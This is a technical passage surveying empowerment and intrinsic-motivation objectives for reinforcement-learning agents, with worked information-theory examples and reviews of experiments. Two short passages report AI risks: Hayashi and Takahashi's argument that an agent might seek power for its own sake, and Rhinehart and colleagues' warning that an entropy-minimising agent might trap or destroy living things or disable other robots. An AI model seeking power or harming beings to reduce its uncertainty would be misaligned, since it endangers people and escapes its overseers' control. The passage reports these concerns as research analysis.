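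That shared knowledge matters. Belikov shows what happens when the baseline forecaster doesn't know the current state:

$$I(S,A;\,S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S' \mid S)$$

The extra term measures how well the present predicts the future without using the action. A passenger on a train that runs to a timetable would score highly on it despite having no control over the train.

### A reward from two predictors

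Massari and colleagues rewarded an agent according to how much its action helped predict its next view. They trained one neural network to predict the next view from the current view, and another to predict it from the current view and the action. At each step, the agent received the first network's loss minus the second's, scaled down and added to any reward from the task.

They compared this agent with one that had only the task reward and with a "curious" agent, which also received more reward for views that a network compressed poorly. The agents moved through small grid worlds and saw a seven-by-seven square of tiles. They received a task reward of 1 only when they completed the task. In MultiRoom, the agent had to pass through closed doors to a goal in the third room. In DoorKey, it had to find a key and unlock a door. In KeyCorridor, it had to get a key from behind a door and use it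 to reach a ball. The table gives the number of frames, in millions, that each agent took to solve each task consistently, averaged over ten runs.

| Grid world | Task reward only | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| DoorKey | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| KeyCorridor | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In MultiRoom, both added rewards helped greatly, and curiosity helped more. In DoorKey, none of the differences was statistically significant. When Massari and colleagues left out one run in which two of the agents had failed, the curious agent was faster than the other two, and the empowerment-inspired agent was no faster than the baseline. In KeyCorridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest, but its advantage over the baseline was only just significant (p = 0.041). Massari and colleagues call the results preliminary. They tuned the networks by hand for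 each task and measured how soon agents succeeded rather than how accurate the predictors became. The experiment suggests that a reward of this kind can help an agent explore, but it doesn't settle whether seeking empowerment improves a world model.

The link from this reward to empowerment is also weaker than the simple contest suggests. Each network squeezes its input through a compressed internal code, and its loss includes a charge for the information in that code. Massari and colleagues make three assumptions:

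- The two networks' codes can count as the same variable.
- The two losses miss their ideal values by similar amounts.
- Raising the code's information about the action also raises the action's information about the next view.

The derivation then equates a loss, which training minimises, with an objective that training maximises. Correcting the sign turns the final expression into a penalty on information about the action. This results from the first assumption, because a shared code would predict the next view equally well in both networks, cancelling the gain the reward is meant to capture. The comparison between ideal forecasters doesn't need a shared code, but it works only if both forecasters are close to their best.

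Even with perfect predictors, the reward would measure effective empowerment, so it would fall to zero if the agent settled on one action in each state.

### Control that exists only in the model

The noise term $H(S' \mid A,s)$ depends on the true probabilities, not on what the agent believes. It measures how uncertain a forecaster with a perfect model would be about the next state. A walker on open floor has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment even if it believes it is stuck in a corner.

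Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, the capacity computed from the true dynamics, from subjective empowerment, the capacity computed from the agent's beliefs about those dynamics. They would ideally also want "true" empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do given its mistakes and goals, but they say they have no working definition of it.

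Objective and subjective empowerment can differ even in a very small world. Suppose an agent has two buttons, labelled "heads" and "tails", and either one triggers the toss of a fair coin. The agent believes that each button produces the labelled result with probability 0.9. If it uses both buttons equally, the sums are:

| Quantity | Variety minus noise or loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Objective empowerment | 1 − 1 | 0 |
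| Subjective empowerment | 1 − 0.469 | 0.531 |
| The agent's model, scored on real tosses | 1 − 1.737 | −0.737 |

In the last row, half the tosses match the button and half don't, so the average of $\log_2 q$ is $\tfrac12\log_2 0.9 + \tfrac12\log_2 0.1 = -1.737$. One bit of that loss is irreducible noise, because nobody can predict a fair coin. The remaining 0.737 bits are model error, which is exactly the shortfall below the true value of zero.

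An agent that chooses where to go by subjective empowerment would be drawn to these buttons. Suppose that another pair of buttons elsewhere really does work 85 per cent of the time, and the agent knows this. That pair offers 0.390 bits, so the agent would leave it for the first buttons, where its control is imaginary.

Scoring the model on real outcomes exposes the illusion here because the "1" in the last row is the true variety. If the agent has to learn that baseline too, mistakes can inflate the result. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin flip. The forecaster that is given the button press correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, while the one that isn't given it wrongly gives heads 0.9. Their losses are 1 and 1.737 bits, so the agent appears to have 0.737 bits of influence when it has none. This is a risk for rewards like that of Massari and colleagues, because the forecaster without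 the action usually has the harder job. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a small grid can step to any of four neighbouring cells. A simple model that predicts a single bell curve will centre it between the cells, where the agent never lands, and will spread it widely. The avoidable loss this causes is then counted as the agent's influence.

With enough tosses, ordinary training on log loss would move the model's belief about the buttons from 0.9 towards 0.5, and subjective empowerment would fall towards zero. The empowerment objective gives the agent no reason to make this correction. An agent that could choose its model to raise its subjective empowerment would do better to move from 0.9 to certainty, where subjective empowerment is a full bit. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) notes the apparent conflict between choosing a model for empowerment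 and choosing the model that best accounts for the evidence. One remedy is to reward accuracy separately.

### Does learning raise empowerment?

Yiu and colleagues argue that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will necessarily increase its empowerment, and that increasing its empowerment will lead to a more accurate model. Neither claim is true of objective empowerment. Learning how a light switch works doesn't change the channel from the switch to the lamp. A walker that moves from a corner to open floor gains 0.74 bits of empowerment but may learn nothing new.

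The argument works better for effective empowerment, since someone who doesn't know what a switch does can hardly use it to control a lamp. Learning can raise or lower subjective empowerment. An agent that thought a working switch was broken would raise its estimate, while the agent with the coin would lower its own. Yiu and colleagues themselves observe that reinforcement-learning researchers usually treat empowerment as a feature of environment states and leave the agent's internal model out of the state. They call for a formal theory that would join the two.

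Knowledge does raise the capacity if the formula is conditioned on what the agent knows rather than on the full state of the world. Wilson and colleagues demonstrate this in a T-shaped maze, where the agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the cue shows where it is. An agent that enters either arm can't leave, so it repeats the same experience forever.

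| Position | Variety (bits) | Noise (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| In either arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After visiting the cue | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

At the start, going left and going right both give an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as a single action. The agent can effectively choose only between this gamble and the cue. Once it has seen the cue, each of its three actions leads with certainty to a different observation.

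The agent in this study followed active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to reach preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues conclude that such an agent gains empowerment without having it as an explicit objective. In this maze, a greedy empowerment seeker would also visit the cue, because 1.58 bits of empowerment is more than zero.

But the agent learns only where the cheese is when it visits the cue, not how the maze works, because Wilson and colleagues fixed its beliefs about the dynamics to the truth. They therefore never tested an agent with a wrong model, the case in which objective and subjective empowerment differ. The gain in empowerment also depends on what the agent observes. In a standard software version of the maze, observations include the agent's position, and there are 24 possible combinations. Wilson and colleagues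 report that each action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue.

### The cold start

Agents that have to learn their dynamics initially underestimate their influence, which is the opposite of illusory control. They can't yet predict what their actions do, so they estimate that they have little influence anywhere, even in places where they would have a great deal. They then have no reason to go to those places and learn what their actions do there.

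Skill-learning methods show how this happens. They reward the agent for reaching states that identify which skill it is using. When the agent enters a state it has never visited, the predictor has no data and treats every skill as equally likely, so the reward is zero. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) points out that any step from a familiar state to a new one therefore reduces a positive reward to zero, and the agent learns to stay where it is.

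*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) traces the problem to two kinds of uncertainty that the reward does not distinguish. The predictor may be uncertain because several skills lead to the same state, which only a change in behaviour can fix, or because it has seen too little of that state, which further visits would fix. The paper proposes rewarding the agent for the second kind of uncertainty.

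A decade earlier, Jung, Polani and Stone had used a similar remedy in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Their agent learned its dynamics by Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. For each available action, the agent predicted the next state, computed the empowerment there, and then raised the score according to how unsure the prediction was:

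$$\tilde{c} = c + \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\,(\log_2 N - c)$$

Here *c* is the computed empowerment, *u* is the uncertainty of the prediction, and *N* is the number of action sequences. With 125 sequences, an action whose result the model could not predict at all scored 6.97 bits, the highest possible value. If the computed empowerment was 2 bits and the uncertainty was at the midpoint of its range, the score was 4.48 bits. As the model improved, the bonus for uncertainty shrank and the agent increasingly followed empowerment alone.

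The task was to control a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Although the agent had no reward for getting the pendulum upright, it reached the upright region about 250 steps into its first 500-step episode and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes. Jung and colleagues compared it with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that did have a reward for balancing the pendulum and explored wherever it lacked data. RMAX needed 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. Once trained, RMAX did better on its own cost measure, scoring about 78 against 56.

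Much of the difference in speed may come from the models rather than the objectives. The Gaussian process could generalise from a few samples to nearby states, whereas RMAX used a grid and had to try essentially every action in every cell. RMAX also had to find the reward. Jung and colleagues explain that a Gaussian process would have learned that reward poorly, because the reward was flat outside a tiny region and the model would soon have predicted with high confidence that it was flat everywhere.

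This experiment supports Schmidhuber more than Salge and colleagues on whether empowerment includes accurate prediction. The drive to learn came from the uncertainty bonus, which Jung and colleagues had to add. The agent's model also became accurate only in the limited part of the state space it visited. That was enough to balance a pendulum, but would be a drawback for an agent meant to learn about its world in general. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which compared 24 intrinsic objectives by the world models they produced, found that rewarding novelty worked best in compositional vision tasks.

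The pendulum was the only system that Jung and colleagues tested with a learned model. With the true dynamics supplied, greedy empowerment seekers managed harder tasks:

- **Pendulum.** Looking three steps ahead, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it almost as directly as a controller optimised for that goal.
- **Bicycle.** The agent kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. In many of the failures, no rider could have prevented the fall. A fallen bicycle stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero.
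- **Acrobot.** This is a two-part gymnast on a bar with a motor only at the hips. Looking five steps ahead, the agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. Jung and colleagues had given it a ready-made "balance" action, which works only very near the handstand, so the agent found the position by itself but had help in holding it.

These results show what empowerment can do for an agent that already predicts well, and they leave the cold start untouched.

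Ji and colleagues note that methods for modelling the effects of actions need good coverage of the highly empowered regions, which becomes more demanding as tasks grow more complex. More recently, *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from existing recordings of movement, before the agent takes any action of its own. The recordings have no labels showing what anyone was trying to do, so the method constructs a set of skills and estimates where each would lead by chaining recorded single steps together. It adjusts the skills to make their destinations easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The resulting maps of empowerment looked sensible, and using them as an extra training signal improved exploration in simulated tasks with sparse rewards. The recordings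 still have to include the states that matter, so whoever collects the data has to solve part of the cold-start problem.

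## What changes when prediction accuracy is rewarded as well?

An agent that seeks influence has no separate reason to correct its model of the world, and one remedy is to reward accuracy too. What this does depends on the accuracy term. Write $I$ for the mutual information between the agent's action and the outcome, $L$ for its log loss, $N$ for irreducible noise and $D$ for model error, so that $L = N + D$. With a weight β on the added term, a designer could choose any of these objectives:

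| Added term | Objective |
|---|---|
| Loss penalty | $I - \beta L$ |
| Error penalty | $I - \beta D$ |
| Improvement reward | $I + \beta\,(L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}})$ |

"Before" and "after" refer to the agent's model before and after it learns from new experience. All three terms reward accuracy in some sense, but they can lead the agent to visit different states.

### Four rooms

Suppose first that the agent's model is perfect. Model error is then zero and there is nothing left to improve, so the error penalty and the improvement reward drop out. The loss penalty remains, because even a perfect model cannot predict noise:

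$$I - \beta N = H(S' \mid s) - (1+\beta)\,H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Influence already subtracts the noise once, and the penalty subtracts it again. Four rooms show the effect:

- **Dark room.** Nothing moves, and every action has the same result.
- **Reliable room.** Each of four actions always produces its own outcome.
- **Rich room.** There are eight actions and 16 outcomes. Each action leads to a coin toss between two outcomes that no other action produces.
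- **Noisy room.** All 16 outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does.

| Room | Variety (bits) | Noise (bits) | Influence (bits) | Score with loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rich | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 − β |
| Noisy | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4β |

Without the penalty, the rich room scores higher than the reliable one. The two tie at β = 1, and the reliable room scores higher at any larger weight. Above β = 3, the rich room scores lower than even the dark one, although an agent in the rich room can choose among eight distinguishable results. A designer might want this for a machine whose surprises have serious consequences. But the penalty only makes the agent prefer predictable places. It doesn't improve the agent's beliefs, which were already perfect.

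Accuracy can't replace influence either. If the agent only minimises its log loss, the rooms score 0, 0, −1 and −4. The dark room ties with the reliable one, because the agent can predict both perfectly.

The penalty also changes how often the agent would use each action within a room. In the small noisy channel from earlier, the agent reaches the capacity of 0.322 bits by taking action 1, the unreliable one, 40 per cent of the time. With a loss penalty of β = 1, the best mixture uses action 1 only 12 per cent of the time, and the agent's influence falls to 0.205 bits.

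### A beginner in the same rooms

The other two terms matter while the agent is still learning. Early on, for example, it might know which outcomes occur in each room but not which actions cause them, so it would treat all the outcomes as equally likely.

| Room | Beginner's log loss (bits) | Noise (bits) | Model error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rich | 4 | 1 | 3 |
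| Noisy | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In every room, the beginner's model error equals the influence available there. As in the earlier example of the two forecasters, this influence is how much a forecast improves when the forecaster can use the action.

An error penalty therefore works against the beginner. Its score in each room is (1 − β) times the influence, so at β = 1 all four rooms score zero. Above β = 1, the beginner scores best in the dark and noisy rooms, where it has nothing to learn. It could lower the penalty by studying the other two, but an agent that chooses rooms by their current score would not stay long enough to learn.

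The improvement reward has the opposite effect. The agent receives a total of 2β for learning the reliable room, 3β for learning the rich room, and nothing for the other two. Once its model is accurate, this reward stops and the agent chooses based on influence alone.

To use either term, the agent has to separate model error from noise, but it observes only their sum. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* includes two methods that can help. One trains five predictors on different samples of the same experience and measures how much they disagree. Their disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, even if the outcomes stay random. The other compares the current model's error with that of a copy that updates slowly. Noise raises both errors by about the same amount, so it largely cancels.

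Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) proposed an early reward of this general kind in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*. Their reward is the spread of next states that the agent's model predicts for random actions, minus the model's actual prediction error for the action taken. That prediction error includes both the model error and the noise, which the influence term already subtracts. The reward therefore has the form of an error penalty with β = 1, although it uses distances instead of bits.

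One experiment avoided starting with a poor model by training it first, with a separate curiosity-driven agent, and then holding it fixed. In a world of three connected rooms, the influence-seeking agent moved towards the doors, where it had the most places to go. Because the world had no noise and the model was already trained, the experiment shows little about what the penalty for prediction error does when predictions are poor. Curiosity also did not always produce a better model than random movement. An agent that moved only at random, from random starting points, produced a model with a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the best curious agent that acted randomly half the time and 0.55 for a curious agent that acted randomly nine times in ten.

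### Latent-Predictive Empowerment

An accuracy term can also be used to measure influence correctly without adding a preference for predictable places, as in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024).

They aim to find the largest set of distinguishable skills available from a given state. This requires comparing thousands of slightly different policies, and running each one in the real world would take too long. Their earlier method, Skillset Empowerment, ran them in a simulator. An agent with no simulator would have to learn one, which is hard when its observations are large and partly random.

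Latent-Predictive Empowerment replaces the simulator with a predictor and an encoder. The predictor turns a starting state and a sequence of actions into a short code. The encoder turns the state that actually follows into a code of the same kind. If $Z$ is the skill, $A$ its action sequence, $S_n$ the final state and $W$ the code, the objective is

$$J = I(Z;W \mid s) - \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{predictor}}(W \mid s, A)\,\|\,p_{\text{encoder}}(W \mid s, S_n)\big)$$

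In practice, a variational lower bound replaces the mutual information and measures how well the predicted code identifies the skill. This bound alone would be easy to inflate, because the predictor could give every action sequence its own code even if all of them ended in the same place. The divergence term removes the credit gained this way.

Suppose two equally likely skills use different actions. If they lead to different states, the encoder can match each predicted code exactly, so $J = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If they lead to the same state, the encoder cannot determine which code the predictor chose. At best, it gives each code a probability of one half, which subtracts 1 bit, so $J = 1 - 1 = 0$. The predictor could instead use a single code for both skills, but then the mutual information is zero and $J$ is still zero. In each case, $J$ equals the true mutual information between skill and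 final state.

This would always hold if there were finitely many skills, each skill determined its actions, and the networks could represent any distribution. When the encoder is optimal, $J$ reduces to $I(W;S_n \mid s)$, the information shared by the code and the final state. A code that records the whole action sequence maximizes this information, which then equals $I(Z;S_n \mid s)$.

Under this objective, the agent only has to predict what its actions determine, so noise alone does not lower the score. In the rich room, the encoder can give both results of a coin toss the same code, so the room scores its full 3 bits. The noisy room scores zero because the final state contains no information about the action. The four rooms therefore rank the same as they do under influence alone.

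The actual predictor and encoder are less flexible. The predictor used to improve the policy, for example, can produce only a simple bell-curve distribution. Levy and colleagues prove a more limited result, which rests on two conditions:

- There is a ceiling, $p_{\max}$, on how sharply the final state or the code can identify the skill.
- For some starting state and range of skills, a policy exists that reaches this ceiling for every skill with no mismatch between predictor and encoder.

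Under these conditions, neither $J$ nor $I(Z;S_n \mid s)$ can exceed $H(Z \mid s) + \log p_{\max}$, and a policy that maximizes $J$ by reaching this limit also maximizes the mutual information. The proof covers only the best policy and does not show that $J$ ranks weaker ones correctly. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is less realistic for a wide range of skills, because there may be too few distinct states for every skill.

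The objective also eases the cold-start problem. When a candidate policy includes actions the agent has never tried, the predictor can give them new codes, and nothing in the agent's stored experience contradicts those codes. The policy's score may therefore rise, which leads the agent to try the actions. The agent can drop them afterwards if they only lead to states it could already reach.

Levy and colleagues tested the method in worlds with simple hidden states but complicated observations. In one, the environment moved the agent after every action to the corresponding point in one of four rooms, chosen at random. In another, the agent saw itself as a black square on a coloured QR code that changed completely after each action, so each observation contained 432 largely unpredictable numbers. Both worlds also had a version with an object to carry. Two other worlds had no randomness. One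 was mountain car, in which an underpowered car drives in a valley, and the other was a room where the agent's position had eight coordinates and each action changed them by amounts the agent chose. Skills lasted ten actions in mountain car and five in the four random worlds.

The table gives the size of the learned skill sets in nats, averaged over five training runs. In the column headings, "given" means that the agent had the true simulator.

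| World | Latent-Predictive Empowerment | Simulator, given | Simulator, learned | Codes from BYOL-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 6.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Four rooms with object | 8.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| QR code | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| QR code with object | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Mountain car | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

A value of 8.6 nats, or 12.4 bits, corresponds to about 5,400 distinguishable skills. In the eight-coordinate room, which the table leaves out, the skill sets averaged 15.9 nats. The agent with a learned simulator kept up only in mountain car, the one world in the table without randomness. In the others it had to predict things that didn't affect its control, such as the next QR code, and it predicted them badly. BYOL-Explore also predicts codes instead of full observations, but its training does not push the encoder to give different states different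 codes, so it can miss differences between skills.

These results are good evidence that an agent can measure its influence without an accurate model of everything it sees. Levy and colleagues did not test the skills on tasks, so the results do not show that the skills are useful. The computation took one to four hours on four or eight high-end graphics processors, which is a lot for such small worlds. The method also requires the agent to commit to its actions in advance, and Levy and colleagues say this can make it a poor measure of influence over longer periods.

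### Does minimising free energy maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) proposes more ambitiously that an ideal agent would pursue both accuracy and influence without anyone adding either as a goal. The proposal is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises reward by considering every computable environment it might be in. AIXI requires infinite computation. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans.

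The derivation starts from free energy, which here is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of actions and outcomes and the agent's model of it. Hayashi and Takahashi split it approximately into two parts. With $A$ for a sequence of actions and $S'$ for the resulting history,

$$F \approx \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\log q(S' \mid A, s)}_{\text{prediction error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\log\frac{q(A \mid S', s)}{p(A \mid s)}}_{\text{variational empowerment}}$$

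The prediction error is the log loss, and the other part is the variational lower bound on influence that Mohamed and Rezende used. Minimising the right-hand side would therefore lower the loss and raise the estimate of influence. This objective is the loss penalty with β = 1, so it counts noise twice.

The approximation does not always hold. If the agent's model is perfect, the divergence on the left is zero in every room, so an agent that minimised it would have no reason to prefer the reliable room to the dark one. The right-hand side equals the noise minus the influence, which is −2 bits in the reliable room, but a KL divergence can never be negative. The preference for influence therefore comes from the approximation. Hayashi and Takahashi describe turning the second term "upside down" to obtain an objective to maximise.

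They then split the variational bound into the mutual information minus a divergence:

$$\text{variational empowerment} = I(A;S' \mid s) - \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is AIXI's optimal policy, $\zeta$ is Self-AIXI's current prediction of its own behaviour, and the sum runs over the steps of the sequence. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi treat this as equivalent to maximising variational empowerment and conclude that AIXI maximises empowerment too.

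This last step does not follow, because a smaller divergence tightens the bound without raising the quantity it bounds. Suppose reward is available only in the dark room. The optimal behavior is to go there and stay, so AIXI does this and Self-AIXI learns to do the same. If the divergence falls from 1 bit to zero, the bound rises from −1 to 0, but the agent's influence in the room is still 0 bits, the lowest of any place available to it.

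The derivation also equates two different probabilities. The divergence in a variational bound concerns how well the agent can infer its actions from their outcome, whereas a policy gives the probability of each action before it is taken. In the reliable room, an agent that chooses evenly gives each of the four actions a probability of one quarter, but the outcome then identifies the action with certainty. And if the optimal policy always picks a single best action, as AIXI's does, its effective empowerment in a deterministic world is zero.

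Hayashi and Takahashi also argue informally that an agent often has to reach states where it has more control in order to earn reward. That may be true in many environments, but it depends on where the rewards are and needs separate support. Their paper contains no experiments. They use the result to argue that an agent might seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* examines a related link between empowerment and expected free energy, which active-inference agents minimise when they choose a plan. If the agent has no preferences about what it observes, minimising this quantity maximises the information that observations give about hidden states. The paper argues that this amounts to seeking empowerment, because an agent that chooses its actions also chooses how states change. But an agent can gain information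 about states without influencing them, as a person does when watching a busy street through a window.

### Combining curiosity with influence

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested influence and learning separately and together. Their grid world had ice, where the agent slipped at random, and lava, which ended the episode. The agent started in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava.

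The simpler of their two agents kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. At each step, its reward was one of the following:

- **Novelty**, which is higher in states the agent has rarely visited.
- **Information gain**, the amount by which the agent expects the next observation to change its table. This is a kind of improvement reward.
- **One-step empowerment**, computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.
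- **A combination** of information gain and empowerment, either their sum or their product.

Each version ran five times for 10,000 steps. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never left its starting state and never died. This looks like the cold start again. The table gives every possible result of an untried action the same probability, so an unvisited state appears to offer no influence. With the sum of the two rewards, the agent explored most of the world, avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognised them, and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

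The other agent used DreamerV3, a system that learns a compressed world model from images and trains its behaviour in imagined sequences. It ran for a million steps. With the empowerment reward alone, it explored its starting corner but never got through the gap. Combining the rewards still helped, but less clearly.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents on intrinsic rewards alone in four simpler types of environment, and tested them on tasks in new layouts. Novelty and information gain worked best where nothing was random, while empowerment worked better where walls or obstacles moved unpredictably. Combined rewards generally matched or beat single ones. The agent rewarded for empowerment settled far from obstacles in the predictable environments, but kept moving in the random ones to preserve its influence.

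A flaw in the Dreamer version of information gain explains some of these differences. This version rewards the agent for the gap between the model's prediction and what it inferred after seeing the result, and that gap remains even when the model is perfect. In the noisy room, an agent that knows all 16 outcomes are equally likely still learns 4 bits about the current state each time it looks, so it keeps receiving the reward. An improvement reward would be zero there. In the experiment, the agent that sought information gain became fixated on randomly moving walls and seldom reached the goal. Adding influence may therefore have helped partly by offsetting this flaw.

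### Which objectives lead to useful world models?

The largest comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, examines what experience an agent collects under each of 24 objectives and how useful a world model learned from that experience is. It implements every objective in DreamerV3 and in two variants that don't reconstruct their input images. Nine objectives reward curiosity, mostly through prediction error or uncertainty, four reward visits to rarely seen states, and eleven reward "competency", meaning control or distinguishable skills. The intrinsic reward guides the agent's actions but does not train the world model directly, so differences in the models come from the data.

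The tests included 25 simulated movement tasks and Craftax Classic, a fast version of the Crafter game. In the movement tasks, agents sensed their own joints and first explored for a million steps. Many objectives led to models that supported performance as good as that of an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, agents saw images and first explored for five million steps. The best objective there led to 51 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the task, and many competency objectives did no better than random exploration.

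The study also ranked all 24 objectives in six settings and scored each family from 0 to 100, based on its four best members. Curiosity scored 83, visits to rare states 65 and competency 53. Much of the gap between families probably reflects differences between individual methods. Proto-RL, which seeks rare states, had the highest published average gain over nine settings in which agents adapted to a task, at 25.8 per cent. Never Give Up, a curiosity method that multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, gained 23.8 per cent.

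Never Give Up had the clearest success in Craftax. After exploring, its agent practised the task for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The 500,000 steps don't include the five million steps of exploration, so the saving applies only if the explored model is used for several tasks or if practice on the task is hard to obtain.

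These rankings are weak evidence against empowerment in the full sense. Seven of the eleven competency objectives are skill-learning methods, and the four based directly on empowerment all look one step ahead:

| Objective | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Effective Empowerment | How much the action improves a forecast of the next state, as with Massari and colleagues |
| Empowerment Potential | Capacity of a learned Gaussian channel |
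| Empowerment Process | Information in the same kind of channel under the agent's actual mix of actions |
| Empowerment Progress | Current estimate of capacity minus that of a slowly updating copy |

Empowerment Progress comes closest to combining influence with learning, but it rewards increases in *estimated* capacity, so an agent could earn reward by becoming overconfident about what its actions do.

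Competency methods in Craftax worked better with the two variants that do not reconstruct images. The researchers suspect that mutual information estimates work poorly with large observations, though they did not isolate that cause. The results of Levy and colleagues give only mixed support for predicting codes instead of full observations. Their method, which predicted codes, beat the agent with a learned simulator in the random worlds. The BYOL-Explore agent also predicted codes, but it did worse than the learned-simulator agent in four of the five worlds in the table.

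The study also shows why a low average loss can mislead. In Craftax, the researchers trained policies inside the frozen world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before letting them practise in the game. More training in the model made the policies worse at adapting to the game. The researchers suggest that the model may be accurate in familiar situations but poor on the transitions needed for further progress, so the policy becomes fixed on behaviour suited to the familiar situations. An agent's log loss is averaged over the places it visits, so it can be low simply because the agent stays where prediction is easy.

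### Keeping the world still

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed an agent that tries to minimise the entropy of the states it visits over an episode, which is almost the opposite of keeping options open. The agent should end up in a world that it knows well and that hardly changes.

In the four rooms, this objective has the same weakness as accuracy alone. An agent that repeats one action would visit states with an entropy of 0 bits in the dark room, 0 in the reliable room, 1 in the rich room and 4 in the noisy room. The dark room again ties for the best score, so an agent could do well by hiding there.

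Rhinehart and colleagues' solution is to count what the agent cannot see. Their agent maintains a belief about the whole environment, including objects that are out of view. If something is moving about next door, hiding leaves the agent uncertain about where it is, and the entropy of its beliefs stays high. It does better to find the object and stop it. The reward at time *t* is

$$r_t = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \bar q)$$

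where $q_t$ is the current belief and $\bar q$ is the average of the agent's beliefs so far in the episode. The agent loses reward when its current belief differs from those it has held before. The method, called IC2, works only if the model represents the unseen objects, so a separate exploration policy collects experience wherever seven versions of the model disagree.

In the main test, one room was empty and the other contained moving particles, which the agent could freeze permanently by tagging them. The researchers compared several objectives, training three agents on each for five million steps. The IC2 agent sought out the particles and froze them. An agent that minimised surprise in its observations often hid in the empty room, and an agent that sought information about the current state found the particles and watched them without stopping them. Similarly, in a shooting game, the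 information-seeking agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the centre of its view, while the IC2 agent shot the monsters. In a 3D room with a bouncing box, the IC2 agent usually approached the box and froze it.

Rhinehart and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent for empowerment, estimated with the Gaussian-channel method of Zhao and colleagues. The agent looked at the moving objects in the particle and box worlds somewhat more often than a random agent did, but it did not learn to control them. This test put empowerment at a disadvantage, because the method estimated it from a single image and these worlds hid most of their state. The objectives also define success differently. An agent near a moving particle can influence where it stops, but has no influence over it once it is permanently frozen, so an agent seeking empowerment may have reason not to freeze it.

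Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent with their objective might trap or destroy living things because their behaviour creates uncertainty, unless it expected cooperation to reduce that uncertainty further. Several robots with this objective in one place would probably learn to disable one another.

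## What happens to empowerment as the time horizon grows?

A "long-horizon" empowerment agent can be one of several things, because three different numbers control how far ahead such an agent looks:

- The measurement horizon, *n*, is the number of steps from the first action that counts to the state that shows its effect.
- The horizon discount, λ, matters only when researchers add up empowerment over several values of *n*. It makes the longer horizons count for less.
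- The planning discount, γ, matters when an agent treats the empowerment of each state it visits as a reward. With γ near 1, the agent cares almost as much about later states as about the next one.

Raising *n* changes what the agent measures. Raising γ changes how patiently it pursues whatever it measures.

### A hall with a pit

The grid walker from earlier, which can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, is now in a square hall of 16 cells. A one-way door leads from one corner of the hall into a square pit of four cells. The walker can move around in the pit but can't get out. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the walker can reach within the time horizon. The table gives empowerment in bits.

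| Starting cell | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner opposite the door | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| Central cell nearest the door | 2.32 | 3.46 | 4.25 | 4.32 |
| Corner with the door | 2.00 | 3.17 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Any pit cell | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

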